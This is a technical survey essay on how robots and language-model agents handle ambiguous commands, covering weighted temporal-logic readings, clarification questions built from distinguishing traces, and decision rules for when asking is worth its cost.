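| Criterion | Rooms the robot must check | Probability that they include the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | kitchen | 40% |
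| Maximum coverage | all three | 100% |
| Minimum regret | all three | 100% |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.3 | kitchen and store | 75% |

With δ = 0.3, the kitchen and the store together reach 0.75, above the required 0.7, so the robot drops the lab. The agents that Shah, Li and Shah trained on this case behaved as predicted in the table.

Coverage and minimum regret differ only when the robot can't satisfy every formula. In another of their cases, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 each require a visit to a different place and forbid a third place, while one with a probability of 0.8 requires a visit to the third place. Maximum coverage satisfies the two less likely formulas because they outnumber the other, whereas minimum regret satisfies the more likely formula, which the speaker probably meant. Coverage makes more sense when each formula comes from a different expert whose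 wishes should count equally. Another drawback of coverage for readings of one speaker's command is that splitting an unlikely reading into two similar formulas doubles its influence.

The "minimum regret" criterion uses an average, although its name may suggest protection against the worst case. If p is the total probability of the formulas that a run satisfies, the run's score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the weights are accurate, a robot that maximises this score also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula that the speaker meant, which makes minimum regret the natural choice for an ambiguous command.

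None of the four scores includes travel time. If each room takes 4 minutes, checking all three takes 12, although the speaker asked for only one. A planner could subtract the travel time from the value of satisfying the command. If that value is V minutes, the store is worth adding to the kitchen when 0.35V is more than 4, or V is above 11.4. The lab is worth adding only when V is above 16.

### How the criteria performed on a dinner table

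To plan for several formulas, Shah, Li and Shah compile each one into an automaton and then combine the automata. In the worst case, the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but related formulas rule out many combinations. In their example, two formulas produced only 5 of a possible 12 states. The method covers tasks that the robot can finish and rules that it must not break, but not an endless patrol such as G F kitchen.

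They tested the method on a robot arm that set a table with eight objects, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order because they were stacked. The 25 weighted formulas came from 30 human demonstrations, and the true formula was only the fourth most probable.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs with a violation, out of 20,000 simulated | Different orders of placing the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
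| Most likely formula | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, so a robot that followed only that formula made errors about half the time. On the real arm, this version failed in 8 of 20 runs, while the other three versions never failed. Using three formulas removed nearly all the errors even though none of them was the true formula, presumably because at least one contained the missing constraint.

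The safer versions also used fewer of the 6,720 valid orders because they obeyed constraints that the task didn't require. This matters little when the robot can place the objects equally fast in any order, but in a building with long corridors, the extra constraints could force it to take long detours.

These results support keeping several formulas, but the weights came from demonstrations. Weights from a translator may be much less accurate. For example, Fushimi and colleagues' parser gave only 1% to a plausible reading.

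### Where these methods go wrong

**Impossible readings.** The speaker may want something that she wrongly believes is possible. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that "the bowl" means the one in the cupboard, but the cupboard is locked. A robot that removes infeasible readings gives the other bowl a probability of 1. It then brings the wrong bowl 70% of the time and never mentions the lock. The speaker's beliefs about what is possible are evidence of what she meant, even when they are wrong. CLIPS has a similar weakness because its simulated person plans with the true state of the world, so it could misread someone who walks towards a door that she doesn't know is locked.

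Minimum regret would also lead the robot to bring the other bowl, but that plan would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A score below zero means the plan is more likely to fail the speaker than to satisfy her, and a system could use this as a warning.

Using context to choose a reading can reinforce a prejudice. If a man and a woman are in the room and the speaker says "Take this to the doctor", a language model may assume the man is the doctor because of patterns in its training text. The robot's own history can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot is 64% sure that a speaker wants her goals done in the order she lists them. It follows that order, and she doesn't complain. A speaker with no preference wouldn't have complained either, so her silence isn't evidence for either reading. But a robot that counts each silent run as a success will become more certain that she wants that order.

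Experience with one person can also affect how a system treats another. In Bila and colleagues' experiment, Gemini started to guess more when working with Lisa, and it didn't fully recover when it moved on to Pia, whose omissions were always safe to fill in.

If two contradictory readings of a command have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, no plan can satisfy the speaker more than 55% of the time. A chance constraint with δ = 0.3 doesn't change this. It keeps both formulas, but the robot can satisfy only one, so it still fails at least 45% of the time.

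The robot can sometimes delay the choice by starting with steps that the readings share. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, three gems remained plausible after the instruction, and CLIPS fetched a key that suited all three. Eventually the plans diverge, and CLIPS cannot ask which reading is meant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave asking questions to future work.

**Constraints that no candidate contains.** If every candidate for "Take the soup to room 4" is a version of F delivered, a plan that crosses the wet floor can satisfy all of them and get the highest score under all four criteria. The probabilities sum to 1 only because PUnS assumes that the set contains the right formula. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, a plan that satisfies every candidate is guaranteed only a 90% chance of being right.

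A shared plan can even cause harm that neither reading would cause alone. Suppose there are two boxes by the stairs and someone says "Throw out the box by the stairs." The candidate formulas are F thrown_1 and F thrown_2, and a robot that throws out both boxes satisfies both. Each formula is missing the condition that the other box must stay. Adding it gives F thrown_1 ∧ G ¬thrown_2 and F thrown_2 ∧ G ¬thrown_1. No run can satisfy both of these, so the robot has to find out which box the speaker means.

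## Clarification questions built from differences between formulas

When no plan satisfies every reading, as with the two boxes by the stairs, the robot can ask the speaker which reading she means. Most speakers can't read formulas, so showing them to her would rarely help, but she can probably judge whether a single run of the robot does what she meant. If that run is a distinguishing trace, which satisfies some of the formulas and violates others, a reliable answer eliminates at least one formula.

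### How to build the question

1. The system removes equivalent candidates, including those that are equivalent within the environment. Otherwise it could waste effort on a difference that no run can show.
2. For each remaining pair of formulas φ and ψ, a solver searches for a distinguishing trace, as in the equivalence test described earlier. The trace has to satisfy μ ∧ φ ∧ ¬ψ or μ ∧ ψ ∧ ¬φ, where μ describes the environment.
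3. The system picks the most informative trace. Let a be the total probability of the candidates that a trace satisfies. A reliable speaker accepts the trace with probability a, so her answer is worth the entropy of a split into a and 1 − a, which is highest when a is 0.5.
4. The system describes or draws the trace, and the speaker accepts or rejects it.
5. The system updates the probabilities. If the speaker's answers are wrong with probability e, it multiplies the probability of each formula that agrees with her answer by 1 − e, multiplies the others by e, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

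The system repeats the last three steps until one formula is probable enough or another question would cost more than it is worth.

### Ordered and unordered visits

This example reuses the command "check the kitchen and the lab", with the four visit formulas as candidates. Their invented probabilities are 0.50 for the plain visit, 0.30 for the sequenced visit, 0.15 for the ordered visit and 0.05 for the strict ordered visit.

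| Run | Formulas it satisfies | Probability that she accepts | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, lab | all four | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| lab, kitchen | visit | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| lab, kitchen, lab | visit, sequenced | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| kitchen, corridor, kitchen, lab | visit, sequenced, ordered | 0.95 | 0.29 bits |

The best question is whether the robot may check the lab, then the kitchen, and then stop. If the speaker says yes, only the plain visit formula remains. If she says no, the sequenced formula rises to 0.6, and the next question should be about the run "lab, kitchen, lab".

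Asking about the run in the first row is useless, because she will approve it whichever formula she means. Systems that preview their plan and ask for confirmation have this weakness. If the plan happens to be "kitchen, lab", the speaker can say yes without revealing anything about the order.

Users can also answer by mistake. With an error rate of 15%, accepting "lab, kitchen" raises the probability of the plain visit formula only to 0.85. A system that deletes formulas after a single answer could not recover if that answer was wrong.

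### Splitting by probability or by number

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARTEMIS that counts formulas instead of adding up their probabilities. It looks for a trace that satisfies about half of the remaining candidates. In the example above, it would start with "lab, kitchen, lab", which splits the four formulas evenly, and it would always finish in two questions. The probability rule takes one to three questions, averaging 1.7 if the probabilities are right. Counting therefore seems safer when the probabilities are doubtful, as with the parser that gave 1% to a plausible reading.

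*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) uses an older rule that separates only the two top-ranked formulas. An answer may remove just one candidate, so n candidates can take up to n − 1 questions. Questions that halve the candidate set usually reduce this to about log₂ n. In Mendoza and colleagues' main example, ARTEMIS narrows nine candidates for the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup" to one after three questions.

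A question can't always halve the candidates. Suppose ten boxes are by the stairs and the speaker wants exactly one of them thrown out. Each run satisfies at most one of the ten formulas, so a rejection removes only one candidate, and finding the right box can take nine yes-or-no questions, compared with one multiple-choice question. Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge this limit and prove that halving works for nearly all sets of candidates when n is large. But they count all sets equally, and the readings of a real command are not a random set.

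ARTEMIS also simplifies each trace. A language model first splits the requirement into parts and translates each one into a restricted form of English with a fixed meaning in temporal logic. The user has to confirm that the parts cover the whole requirement, and then answers questions about one part at a time. For the pull-up phrase, the traces show only whether the pull-up command is on at each step, and leave out the sensor limits and failure flags. For requirements with more than ten candidates, Mendoza and colleagues report that ARTEMIS reduced validation effort by a factor of 2.5 on average compared with earlier methods.

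### An early system and its user study

Danas, Nelson and colleagues built the components of such a system in *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery* (2019). Their translator, a neural network trained on crowdsourced commands, ranked the correct LTL formula first for 78% to 80% of unseen commands. When beam search kept the ten most probable formulas, the correct one was among them 98% to 99% of the time. Most of the errors this recovers involve a single wrong operator or place name. Danas and colleagues do not expect the method to work for formulas longer than those in the training data, such as the one for "go to landmark one without leaving green room".

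To find distinguishing runs, they described the robot's world in Alloy, a tool that searches for examples satisfying a set of logical constraints. One of their commands is to avoid room 1 until the robot goes to landmark 1. The correct formula is ¬room_1 U landmark_1, and a wrong candidate, ¬landmark_1 U room_1, swaps the two places. Because the landmark is inside the room on their map, Alloy finds no run that satisfies only the correct formula. It does find one that satisfies both formulas and one that satisfies only the wrong one. The only useful question is therefore about a run in which the robot enters the room somewhere other than at the landmark, which the speaker should reject.

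Comparing formulas in pairs becomes slow with ten candidates. Danas and colleagues extended Alloy with soft constraints to find, for each formula, a run that satisfies it and as few of the others as possible. The robot then asks which of these runs is correct.

Asking the speaker to pick one run can mislead when the formulas are nested. For the four visit formulas, the method would produce the four runs in the table above, and a speaker who doesn't care about the order would accept all of them. If she has to pick one, she may well pick "kitchen, lab", which would select the strictest formula. Letting her mark every acceptable run would be better. Four marks would indicate the plain visit formula, three the sequenced one, two the ordered one and one the strict one.

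Processing ten formulas took 3 to 20 seconds on an 8-by-8 grid when the solver worked out every move. It took 1 to 2 seconds when the description included only rooms and landmarks, not grid squares, which is enough detail to tell the formulas apart. Danas and colleagues expected times in practice to be near the lower end, because one or two of the ten formulas are usually ungrammatical and many others are equivalent or unsatisfiable on the map.

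Danas and colleagues also tested whether people can judge such runs. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 100 workers each completed 38 tasks, deciding in each whether a run satisfied a command. Earlier workers had found these commands hard to write. The scores seemed to fall into two clusters, with only one worker between 68% and 74%. Danas and colleagues discarded the 36% of workers who scored below 68%, noting that an earlier study had found about 40% of workers on the platform to be disingenuous. They concluded that a genuine user answers correctly 75% to 100% of the time.

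That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because removing the workers with low scores guarantees that the rest have high ones. Some of those removed were probably careless, but others may have tried and found the task confusing. Someone who only guessed would have less than a 5% chance of scoring at least 66%, so workers just under the cutoff were probably making an effort. A check that didn't depend on the score, such as a few trivial questions, would have separated careless workers from confused ones. On the other hand, the workers were judging commands that other people had written, and speakers should find it easier to judge their own.

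Nobody tested the whole system, but Danas and colleagues extrapolated from the separate results that questions would raise accuracy from about 80% to between 94% and 99%, depending on the user. They don't show the calculation, but the range matches 80% + 19% × 0.75 at the low end and 80% + 19% at the high end. If that is how they got it, the estimate assumes that users make mistakes only on the commands the translator got wrong, and a robot can't know which commands those are. If it asked about every command and always followed the answer, it would end up with the right formula about 74% of the time (0.99 × 0.75) with a user who is 75% accurate, less than the roughly 80% it gets without asking.

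The update in step 5 avoids this. Suppose the top formula has a probability of 0.8 and the user rejects a run that satisfies only that formula. If the user's answers are 75% accurate, the formula's probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or about 57%. It is still the most likely formula, so the robot should ask again before abandoning it.

### Invented worlds and missing readings

In LtlTalk, a system by Gavran and colleagues, the user types a command and steers a simulated robot through one example of it. The system counts any run that stops partway through the example as a failure, on the assumption that the user did no more than necessary. A solver then generates short candidate formulas that fit the example and share vocabulary with the command.

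For the command "take one red item from (7,4)", the candidate formulas require picking up one red item there, one item of any colour, every red item, or every red item after crossing a wet tile. LtlTalk first shows the robot picking up a green triangle, which the user rejects. It then shows the robot taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepts this, which leaves only the first candidate.

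The solver generates both a world and a run for each question, favoring simple worlds and short runs. The questions can therefore cover differences between formulas that the user's own world doesn't show. If the user's world has only one red item at (7,4), taking one red item and taking every red item are equivalent in that world. LtlTalk still has to determine which one the user means, because it generalizes each translation into a rule for later commands.

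In tests on ten tasks with five runs each, LtlTalk asked 2.4 questions on average, and the user would have waited less than ten seconds in total. LtlTalk initially ranked the intended formula first in 15 of the 50 runs and included it among the five candidates in 38. By asking questions, it identified the intended formula in all 38 of those runs.

One of the two tasks that failed was "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)". The intended formula leaves the order open, but it was longer than the default limit allowed. When Gavran and colleagues raised the limit, LtlTalk still learned a formula that required getting the first item before the second. The user's example had to visit one place before the other, so the ordered formula fit it too. The solver favors short formulas, and the ordered one has three symbols in LtlTalk's notation instead of five. A second example solved the problem.

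The questions cannot reveal that the intended formula is missing from the candidate set, because any answer the user gives about a distinguishing trace is consistent with at least one candidate. A system that deletes formulas until one is left will therefore always end up with a formula, even in this case.

To catch such an error, the system has to ask the speaker about a run that violates the surviving formula but that she might accept, such as one where the robot collects the items in the opposite order. If she accepts that run, the ordered formula is wrong. The calculation in step 3 gives this question a value of 0 bits because it assumes that the candidate set contains the right formula. The system therefore needs to reserve some probability for a reading it hasn't listed.

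### Direct questions and editable translations

Some systems ask about the task in words. DialogueSTL (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022, *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*) asks four types of question. Three are about the order of tasks, missing details of an action (such as which item to pick up) and missing time limits. The fourth is a request for a paraphrase, used when the system can't confidently match a phrase to a proposition.

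For "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", it generates nine candidate formulas and asks whether the two tasks should run in sequence. A yes removes six of them. The remaining three differ in when the robot has to act:

- lamp ∧ cube
- lamp ∧ F_I cube
- F_I (lamp ∧ F_I cube)

The user's demonstration resolves the remaining ambiguity. The lamp is off at the start, so the first two formulas fail and only the third remains. The system then fills in the time limits, which gives F_[0,15] (lamp ∧ F_[0,10] cube).

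The wording of a question about order affects which formulas the system keeps. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that, instead of asking whether the lamp must come first, the system could ask whether "turn on the lamp and then pick up the cube" is acceptable, and they interpret a yes to either question in the same way. A speaker who doesn't care about the order would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, because lamp-then-cube is one of the orders she accepts. The system would then delete F lamp ∧ F cube, the formula she meant. To find out whether order matters, it should ask whether the reverse order is acceptable.

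The nl2spec system by Cosler and colleagues instead lets users correct the translation directly. A language model translates the whole sentence and also each of its phrases separately. The user can edit, add or delete these phrase translations, or choose an alternative from a menu, and the model then translates the sentence again with the corrections in its prompt.

In one example, an expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" and meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b at the same step as a or at the next one. The model produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. Changing the translation of "b must hold in the next two steps" to b ∨ X b corrected the formula. With Codex, such edits raised the number of correct translations from 16 to 31 of 36 test sentences, taking an average of 1.86 rounds per corrected sentence. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number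 rose from 12 to 21.

Unlike a trace question, an edit can introduce a reading that none of the candidates contained. It also shows which phrase caused the problem. But the user has to know enough temporal logic to write b ∨ X b, so this works for engineers and not for people without that training.

### ClarifySTL

Fang and colleagues' ClarifySTL asks its questions in words but uses candidate formulas to choose them. It looks first for missing information, then for ambiguity, and repeats each stage until it detects no further problem.

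The vagueness detector is a LLaMA 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to recognise missing time windows, numbers and logical connections. The ambiguity detector also uses LLaMA 3, but with its weights frozen. A small network is trained on the model's internal representations of sentences to place two slightly different encodings of the same sentence close together, and encodings of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences far apart. A classifier then labels each sentence as ambiguous or unambiguous.

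GPT-4o generated the training data by introducing defects into complete requirements, such as by deleting a threshold or replacing a signal's name with "it". On test data made in the same way, the vagueness detector was 91.1% accurate and the ambiguity detector 93.1%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 67.1% and 54.4%, and three computer science students with brief training scored 79.3% and 72.0%. Since GPT-4o wrote the defects for both training and testing, the detectors may partly have learned patterns specific to its writing. However, the detectors did about as well on defective requirements that Fang and colleagues found in the two original benchmarks. Those requirements are about signals, so the result is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on robot commands such as "reach B or reach C while avoiding A".

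If a requirement is vague, GPT-4o generates a question about the missing detail, such as the size of a decrease. If it is ambiguous, the system samples several STL formulas and translates each one back into English with fixed wording. GPT-4o then compares the translations with the original sentence, writes a report of the differences, and generates a question about them.

With back-translation, 94.6% of the ambiguity questions identified the real problem, as judged by three raters with STL experience. This fell to 67.1% when GPT-4o compared the formulas directly, and to 45.6% when it wrote questions without any candidate formulas. The study did not test a solver, which would find differences exactly, or newer models, which may be better at comparing formulas. Using more candidates improved the questions up to about three. Beyond that the gains were small, and too many candidates made the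 questions worse. Adding some erroneous candidates lowered the share of correct questions only from 95.1% to 94.3%. Given 50 unambiguous requirements, the GPT-4o version asked no questions, though two of its outputs were unusable.

The clarified requirements led to better formulas:

| Measure | Benchmark | Best system without questions | ClarifySTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula accuracy | DeepSTL | 52.8% | 67.1% |
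| | STL-DivEn | 57.2% | 70.7% |
| Agreement on sampled signals | DeepSTL | 70.3% | 82.7% |
| | STL-DivEn | 73.6% | 84.9% |

Formula accuracy here is the share of symbols that match the reference formula at the same position, so 67.1% doesn't mean two thirds of the formulas were correct. The second measure is more informative. It gives the share of test signals that either satisfy both the generated formula and the reference or violate both.

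Human judges rated 91.5% to 98.4% of ClarifySTL's final formulas correct on requirements with a known defect, depending on the benchmark and the type of defect. Claude 4 Sonnet, using the same two stages with only a general prompt, reached 61.1% to 82.4%. ClarifySTL averaged 3.7 rounds per requirement, which is reasonable for an engineer specifying a controller but too many for most household commands.

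It is unclear how the participants knew the right answers. They hadn't written the requirements, and a reader can't work out a missing threshold from the text. Fang and colleagues don't say whether the participants saw the original, complete requirements. If they did, the experiment is a useful test of whether the system can extract known information, but not of whether users can supply the right information themselves.

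The system's final step also has no check. In the example discussed earlier, the ambiguity detector approved the clarified sentence, but the language model still started the 30-second period at time zero and not when x1 first exceeds 0.2. Let h stand for "x1 exceeds 0.2" and d for the required decrease in x2. For a sampled signal that stays at or below 0.2 until second 10, a formula that follows the user's answer is

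F_[10,150] h → (¬h U_[10,150] (h ∧ G_[0,30] d))

A trace question would have exposed the error. The system could draw two curves. In this run, x1 first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, and x2 stays low for the first 30 seconds but is high from second 100 to second 130. The run satisfies the printed formula, but the user would reject it.

### Which questions people can answer

No study of these systems compares different kinds of question with the same users, and most of the tests did not involve ordinary speakers.

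| System | What the user does | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Danas and colleagues | judges drawn runs | 100 crowd workers, 36% of them discarded |
| LtlTalk | judges runs in invented worlds | apparently a program that knew the right formula |
| DialogueSTL | answers in words, gives demonstrations | an "oracle" user, whose answers are correct by definition |
| nl2spec | edits parts of the formula | apparently the researchers |
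| ClarifySTL | answers in words | 10 people with at least three years of STL experience |

Only the first test shows how well untrained people answer, and it suggests that a robot's users will make mistakes. Mendoza and colleagues argue that judging one trace is often easier than judging a formula, which must be right about every trace. That is plausible, but Danas and colleagues' workers had trouble even with traces, so how the system presents them probably matters a lot.

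A trace includes details irrelevant to the question. If the robot passes through a bedroom on its way from the lab to the kitchen, the speaker may reject the run because of the bedroom, and the system will infer that she cares about the order. LtlTalk reduces this risk by favoring short runs and simple worlds. Another remedy is to show two runs that differ only in the feature being asked about.

People may also reject a run because it is inefficient. A speaker who wants both rooms checked in any order might reject "lab, kitchen, lab" because the second visit to the lab is pointless. The plain visit formula allows that run, so her rejection would wrongly eliminate the formula. The system should ask whether the run would count as completing the task, not whether she would like the robot to do it that way.

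Questions in words avoid these problems but can bring back the original ambiguity. For example, answering yes to "Should the robot check the kitchen before the lab?" fits both the sequenced and the ordered formula. Combining the two forms by describing a specific run in words may work best, as in "The robot checks the lab, then the kitchen, and stops. Is the job done?" Without "and stops", the speaker might assume that the robot will return to the lab.

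The answer options can be leading too. "Which room should the robot check first?" forces a speaker with no preference to choose one, and the robot then follows a sequence she never wanted. The list needs an "either order" option and, as in KnowNo, a "something else" option in case the intended reading is missing. If she chooses "something else" and explains, the system has to translate her explanation and should test the new formula on at least one run before acting on it.

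## When a question is worth its cost

Asking the speaker about a distinguishing trace takes her time, and she may give the wrong answer. The robot should ask only if the likely benefit to her outweighs both drawbacks.

### A rule for asking or guessing

Let p be the probability of the best reading, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, c the cost of a question, and e the chance that the answer leads the robot to a wrong reading. L and c need the same unit, such as minutes of the speaker's time. A robot that guesses has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. A robot that asks and then follows the answer has an expected loss of c + eL. Asking is better when

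(1 − p − e)L > c

| p | e | c | L | (1 − p − e)L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 4 | ask |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | guess |
| 0.92 | 0.1 | 0 | any | negative | guess |

Suppose a speaker tells a robot "Bring me the folder", and there are two folders in a building ten minutes away. Fetching the wrong one wastes 20 minutes. A one-minute question lowers the chance of this from 30% to 10%, which saves 4 minutes on average. If the folders are on a shelf one minute away, the same question saves only 0.4 minutes, less than the time it takes to ask, so the robot should guess. In the last row, the robot's guess is wrong 8% of the time and the speaker's answer is wrong 10% of the time, so following her answers makes the robot less accurate even if asking takes no time.

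This last result assumes that the robot always follows her answer. If there are two readings and the robot instead updates its probabilities as in the previous section, an answer that contradicts its guess only lowers the probability of that guess from 0.92 to 0.56. The robot therefore keeps its guess, and the question neither helps nor hurts.

Danas and colleagues report that genuine users were 75% to 100% accurate, so the error rate e could be as high as 0.25. At that value, asking about the folders ten minutes away only breaks even.

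Here, p should be the probability that the robot's plan satisfies the intended reading of the command. If one plan satisfies several readings, p is their combined probability, so the robot may have little reason to ask.

### Why a fixed confidence threshold is not enough

Solving the rule for p gives a threshold. The robot should ask when p is below 1 − e − c/L. With e = 0.1 and c = 1, the threshold depends on the stakes:

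| Loss from a wrong reading | Ask when p is below |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.40 |
| 5 minutes | 0.70 |
| 20 minutes | 0.85 |
| 200 minutes | 0.895 |

A robot that always asks when p is below 0.8 makes two kinds of mistake. At p = 0.7, it asks about the folders on the nearby shelf, although the answer isn't worth the minute it takes. At p = 0.85 with 200 minutes at stake, it guesses, although a one-minute question would save 10 minutes on average. Conformal thresholds also don't account for L, because coverage counts every error equally.

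Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make the same criticism of confidence thresholds for language-model agents. Their agent compares the expected gain from a question with the effort it demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when questions demanded a lot of effort. Someone still has to put a value on mistakes and on the user's effort, although Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free.

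A planner can sometimes calculate L. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), an agent has to solve an optimisation problem with some facts missing, and can ask an operator who knows them about specific objects. A solver calculates how much each missing fact matters to the decision, so the value of a question doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A robot's planner could do something similar with two formulas. It would find the best plan for each, then calculate how much work it would take to put things right if the other formula was intended.

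### Two origins of the idea

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut reads an email, estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting, and then opens the calendar, asks, or does nothing. Each combination of action and user's wish has a value between 0 and 1. Here are some invented values:

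| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The best choice is to do nothing if the probability is below 0.29, ask if it is between 0.29 and 0.67, and open the calendar if it is above 0.67. These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted calendar would be worth 0 instead of 0.2, the upper threshold rises to 0.75. LookOut also lets users set either the values or the two thresholds.

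The ask-or-guess rule needs only one threshold because someone who gives a robot a command does want something done.

The second origin is robotics. In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, Tellex, Thaker and colleagues developed a strategy for choosing targeted questions when a robot fails to understand a command. In *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (2013), Deits and colleagues chose the question that would most reduce uncertainty, measured as entropy, about what the command refers to. Their robot asked its question right after the command, so the method determined which question to ask but not when to ask it.

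Entropy doesn't include L either, so a robot that uses it to choose questions can ask the wrong one. Suppose the robot is split 50–50 between two corridors, and taking the wrong one wastes a minute. It is also split 90–10 on whether a package is fragile, and a wrong guess wastes 50 minutes. A perfectly reliable answer about the corridor provides 1 bit and saves 0.5 minutes on average. An equally reliable answer about the package saves 5 minutes on average, but the robot would ask about the corridor because the package answer provides only 0.47 bits.

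### What the simple rule leaves out

The robot may be able to correct a mistake after the speaker sees it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this possibility in the calculation. Its agent samples a possible user intent, simulates how that user would correct an action, and estimates the reward from acting again afterwards. Bringing the wrong bowl from the counter then serves partly as a question, because the speaker will say "the other one". Being able to correct the mistake lowers L, which favours guessing.

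Throwing out the wrong box may be irreversible. If L is 1,000, with p = 0.7 and e = 0.1 as before, the expected loss is 300 from guessing and 101 from asking once. Leaving both boxes in place might mean a loss of only 30 for the speaker. The rule compares only guessing and asking, so a robot following it would ask and then act on an answer that is wrong 10% of the time. For irreversible actions, the robot also needs the option to decline or to ask for confirmation.

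Two questions can be useful even when one is not. Suppose there are two readings in the case with p = 0.92 and e = 0.1. The robot asks again only if the first answer goes against its guess, and changes its mind only if both answers do. If the speaker's errors are independent, the chance of acting on the wrong reading falls from 8% to 2.4%, for an average of 1.16 questions. At a minute each, this is worthwhile if L is above about 21 minutes. A robot that values questions one at a time would never ask the first. But the errors may not be independent, because a speaker who misunderstood the first question may well misunderstand the second in the same way.

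If the user doesn't answer, LookOut waits for a time that depends on how likely they are to want its help, then makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. A robot carrying soup can't do the same, so it needs a default, such as putting the soup down somewhere safe. While it waits, it can also begin with steps that all the readings share, so that waiting doesn't delay the task until the readings diverge.

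Horvitz also recommends doing less when uncertain. When LookOut can't work out the day of a meeting, it shows the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, a robot could bring both folders if it can carry them.

An answer may also settle later commands. In the nearby-shelf case, a question takes one minute and saves 0.4 minutes per command, so it saves time overall if the answer applies to at least three commands. Abugurain and Park (2024), in *Integrating Disambiguation and User Preferences into Large Language Models*, built a navigation system that translates commands into LTL and remembers preferences. If someone says "Go to the room I like the most", it asks which room that is and doesn't ask again. They separate preferences, which belong to one user, from ambiguity in the sentence itself. Answers that resolve ambiguity can be harder to reuse. For example, one of their ambiguous commands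 refers to the room that "feels less crowded", and the answer could be out of date within an hour. A wrong answer also does more damage if the robot stores it, because it can affect later commands.

In *Robots that Learn to Communicate through Natural Human Dialog*, Yedidsion describes a more extreme form of reuse. An agent fetching a green bottle may ask whether the user would describe some other object as red. The answer doesn't help with the current request but may help with later ones.

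### How people respond to robots that ask

There is little evidence on how many questions people will tolerate from a robot, so the value of c is mostly guesswork. Yedidsion reports that an inquisitive agent was more accurate and that people rated it as more fun to interact with. This suggests that questions need not annoy people, but the rating doesn't show whether they would think the robot less competent or tire of its questions after a month at home.

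Choosing questions well can also mean asking fewer of them. In related work that Yedidsion describes, an agent had to find the object that best fitted a phrase. A questioning policy learned by trial and error was more accurate than a static one and needed shorter dialogues. A fetching robot from Brown University follows the same principle. According to Tech Briefs' *Algorithm Improves Robots' Ability to Fetch Objects*, it measures how certain it is about which object the user wants, using both speech and gestures such as pointing.

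The timing of a question also affects how disruptive it is. Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at an email before they opened the scheduling tool. They looked longer at longer messages, but the time levelled off for very long ones. LookOut therefore waits before it offers help, and it can learn a particular user's timing. Similarly, a robot could hold a question until the speaker finishes a phone call, if the task can wait.

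### Whether software agents ask unprompted

Researchers have tested clarifying questions much more thoroughly in software agents. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software issues and had GPT-4o write shorter versions that left out details such as error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered the agents' questions using the full text. Without explicit encouragement, the agents almost never asked anything.

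The researchers then gave each model either a full or a shortened issue, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, the moderate one told the model to check that it had all the information it needed, and the strong one described questions as critical to success. Each cell gives the share of shortened issues on which the model failed to ask, followed by the share of full issues on which it asked needlessly.

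| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at both under the strong prompt. Encouragement mostly made Llama ask more questions, whether or not the issue needed any. Stronger encouragement made DeepSeek ask less. All these models are now old. The test may also underrate some of them because it counts only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that reads the code first and asks later would count as failing to ask.

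The best prompt depends on how often requests are incomplete. The moderate prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's rate of missed questions on incomplete requests by 72 percentage points, but raised its rate of needless questions on complete ones by 24 points. If half of requests are incomplete, the prompt helps as long as a missed question does more than a third as much harm as a needless one. If only a tenth are incomplete, a missed question has to do more than three times as much harm for the prompt to help.

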